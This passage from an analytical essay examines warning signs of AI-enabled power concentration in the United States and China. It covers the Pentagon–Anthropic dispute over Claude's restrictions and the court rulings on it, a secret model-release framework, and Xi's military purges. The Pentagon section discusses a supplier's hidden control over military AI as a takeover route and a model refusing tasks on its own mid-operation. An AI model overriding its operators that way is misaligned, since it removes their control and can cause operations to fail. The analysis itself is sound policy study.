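There is a good case for early access because, like Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, it gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the model. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, accepts much of this case and thinks the order contains the basis of a workable system, but would have made it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to bypass ordinary rule-making and accountability. A compulsory scheme with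 published criteria would partly satisfy them both.

OpenAI had recently agreed to supply the Pentagon and still had to hold back a model, which is evidence that the export order was not punishment for Anthropic's existing dispute with the Pentagon. However, the government sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic an order, and outsiders can't tell whether that difference came from the models or from the companies' politics without knowing the government's criteria. Conner points out that the administration has not published its framework, so it is unclear which models it covers and even who has access to it. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in November 2026, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

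Testing a model for a month is also very different from being the only office allowed to use it. The arrangement would become a stronger warning sign if officials began using unreleased models for their own work, or extended the testing period indefinitely, while Congress and the courts had to wait for access.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon dispute has left a much better record, because both sides had to give documents to judges. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.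 It argued that Claude could not yet wage autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

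Hegseth's main argument was that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, and that a technology company should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. He also warned that a future version of Claude might contain hidden flaws. At the appeal hearing, the government's lawyer said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Someone guarding against a takeover can't dismiss these worries, because a supplier with hidden control over an army's AI could carry one out.

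The evidence for this danger was weak. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government on 27 August 2026. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael finished three days after Hegseth had announced the outcome. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

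The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised it in the press. But officials had also acted as if they did trust the company. Days before calling Anthropic a danger to national security, Hegseth had proposed using a law for companies essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

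However, Hegseth had used two laws, and a different court reviewed the designation he made under the other one. On 25 September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. The majority called the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. That warning is consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic can't switch Claude off from outside, because a model could refuse a task on its own. Testing before use should catch some of these refusals, but probably not all.

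The two laws also define the risk differently. In *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, 杨 explains that the law in the California case covers only adversaries who might deliberately sabotage a system, while the one in the Washington case doesn't require a bad motive. The courts could therefore disagree about the designation without either misreading its own statute, but they plainly conflict on retaliation.

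Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* mentions that Trump appointed both judges in the majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao. Their votes are weak evidence of improper influence, because they had already been appointed for life when they voted, and presidents tend to choose judges who already favour broad executive power.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

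Hegseth went beyond buying elsewhere, because his order to contractors also covered business unrelated to the military. That fits the warning sign of a supplier punished for refusing some uses of its product. His purpose is much less clear. He may have wanted reliable tools, or to make an example of a critic, or to remove limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Neither court found that anyone in the government planned to use Claude to stay in power.

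The effect on other companies doesn't depend on his purpose. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A supplier that has watched this dispute will think harder before refusing any demand, including one that is part of a takeover. But Anthropic's executives are unelected and could change their limits at any time, so it would be safer for Congress to decide which uses to forbid.

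### China's purges

In October 2025, China's defence ministry announced that the Communist Party had expelled nine senior officers. They included He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In January 2026, the ministry announced investigations of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, who ran the joint staff. Of the commission's seven members after the October 2022 party congress, only Xi Jinping and Zhang Shengmin, its head of discipline, remained.

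Officially, the purged officers had committed serious violations of discipline and law, which usually means corruption. Corruption is a plausible reason, since Chinese officers have a long history of buying promotions and taking bribes on equipment contracts. But the army's newspaper also accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of undermining the system that gives the commission's chairman, Xi, the final word. Bribery alone wouldn't explain that accusation, which was about power.

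The purge also doesn't show whether Xi is strong or frightened. A ruler as secure as Svolik's established autocrats can safely purge his closest allies, but one who fears a plot may purge the same people. Several of the purged men owed their promotions to Xi, which fits both explanations.

Mattingly's research suggests comparing the loyalty and combat experience of the officers who succeed Zhang Youxia and Liu. That comparison would be less informative than usual, because China last fought a major war in 1979. Zhang and Liu were among the few senior officers who had seen combat, so almost anyone Xi chose would have less experience. Detailed public trials would be more informative. The corruption explanation would become more convincing if prosecutors described particular contracts and payments, and punished officers from rival networks alike.

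### A new base of support for Xi?

In March 2023, the party created the Central Science and Technology Commission to direct national policy on science and technology, including AI. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and former chief of staff to Xi, reportedly heads it. The timing could be innocent, because the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China five months earlier, which gave the government good reason to coordinate its ministries to build its own chips.

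The commission brings oversight of AI closer to Xi, but overseeing the industry doesn't by itself give him sole use of its products. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, so rival officials could run them too. It is unknown whether Xi's office also has more capable systems that others can't use.

*Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire, 2026) suggests another way AI could strengthen Xi. Kaire first studied dictatorships that opened up their economies, about half of which became more repressive. Party officials and officers feared losing influence to newly rich business owners. Where these insiders were strong enough to threaten the dictator, he reassured them by cracking down on the opposition. Mexico's presidents, for example, repressed opponents they had long tolerated, to compensate the party elite for accepting economic reforms.

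New wealth can also help a leader against insiders by letting him bring in other allies. For China, Kaire points to the new commission, state support for AI firms that share Xi's priorities, and the disciplining of more independent entrepreneurs. If the people who succeed in AI owe their success to Xi, they could become an alternative base of support and give him more freedom in dealing with established elites. Kaire adds, "I do not think we know yet how far that goes."

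The mechanism is the one in selectorate theory, where supporters who know they are replaceable ask for less. But by Knutsen and colleagues' test, AI entrepreneurs count as part of Xi's base only if he would be in more danger without them. They have money and expertise but no troops, and an entrepreneur whom the state can discipline at will can't threaten to withdraw support. They might still make the old elite less useful to Xi, for instance by supplying systems that do the work of officers and security officials.

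The purges make it harder to tell how much Xi needs such people. He may not need new allies against the old ones if he can remove almost a whole military commission without resistance, but he may need them a great deal if he removed it because he felt threatened. Kaire's suggestion would gain support if AI executives began to join the party's Central Committee, or if Xi started using their firms for tasks that the army or the ministries had controlled.

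### What outsiders can see

The five signs are not equally visible in the two countries.

| Sign | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty tests | The rules and questions are public. It is undecided whether officials will suffer for lawful refusals. | The party openly demands loyalty, so finding such a test shows little. |
| Removal of inspectors | A court found the dismissals unlawful. Their purpose is undecided. | The main inspectors answer to the party leadership, so there are few independent ones to remove. |
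| Votes followed by rewards | Anyone can compare roll calls with later appointments, but ordinary party loyalty produces the same pattern. | The 2018 vote to abolish presidential term limits was 2,958 to 2, which reveals nothing about who needed persuading. |
| AI access confined to one office | Undecided while the release framework is secret. | Undecided, because outsiders can't see what the leadership uses. |
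| Suppliers punished | The punishment is documented, but the courts disagree about retaliation. The purpose is undecided. | The state disciplines companies, but a refusal may never become public. |

Jennifer Pan, a scholar of political communication at Stanford, told Truex that AI models on the Chinese market must censor content, and that the regulator regularly publishes reports of the corrections it has ordered. These reports don't show whether a company has ever refused a military or surveillance contract. If none has, that wouldn't tell us whether executives agree with the state or fear it.

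Public anger is easier to observe from abroad than rivalry among leaders. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded a continuing rise in protests despite heavy digital surveillance. There is no equivalent count of disagreements in the Politburo, where a successful challenge to Xi would probably begin.

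More warning signs are public in the United States partly because Anthropic could afford to sue. The Pentagon did not show the company the documents behind its designation until after the lawsuit began, and Michael's friendly email became public through the same case. A smaller supplier might have accepted the terms without telling anyone. The greater number of visible signs therefore doesn't mean the United States is in more danger than China, where Xi already has no term limit, faces no competitive election and answers to no independent court. In China, the signs mainly help show whether his own colleagues could still remove him.

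In both countries, power has moved towards the leader, but centralisation alone doesn't show that anyone intends a takeover. Elected presidents have often wanted more control over their officials, and Chinese leaders have often purged generals. For the United States, whether the government obeys court rulings against it matters more. In March, Lin temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic, and the government had complied for more than five months by the time of her final ruling. Ignoring her order would have been a far more serious warning than any of the dismissals or appointments.
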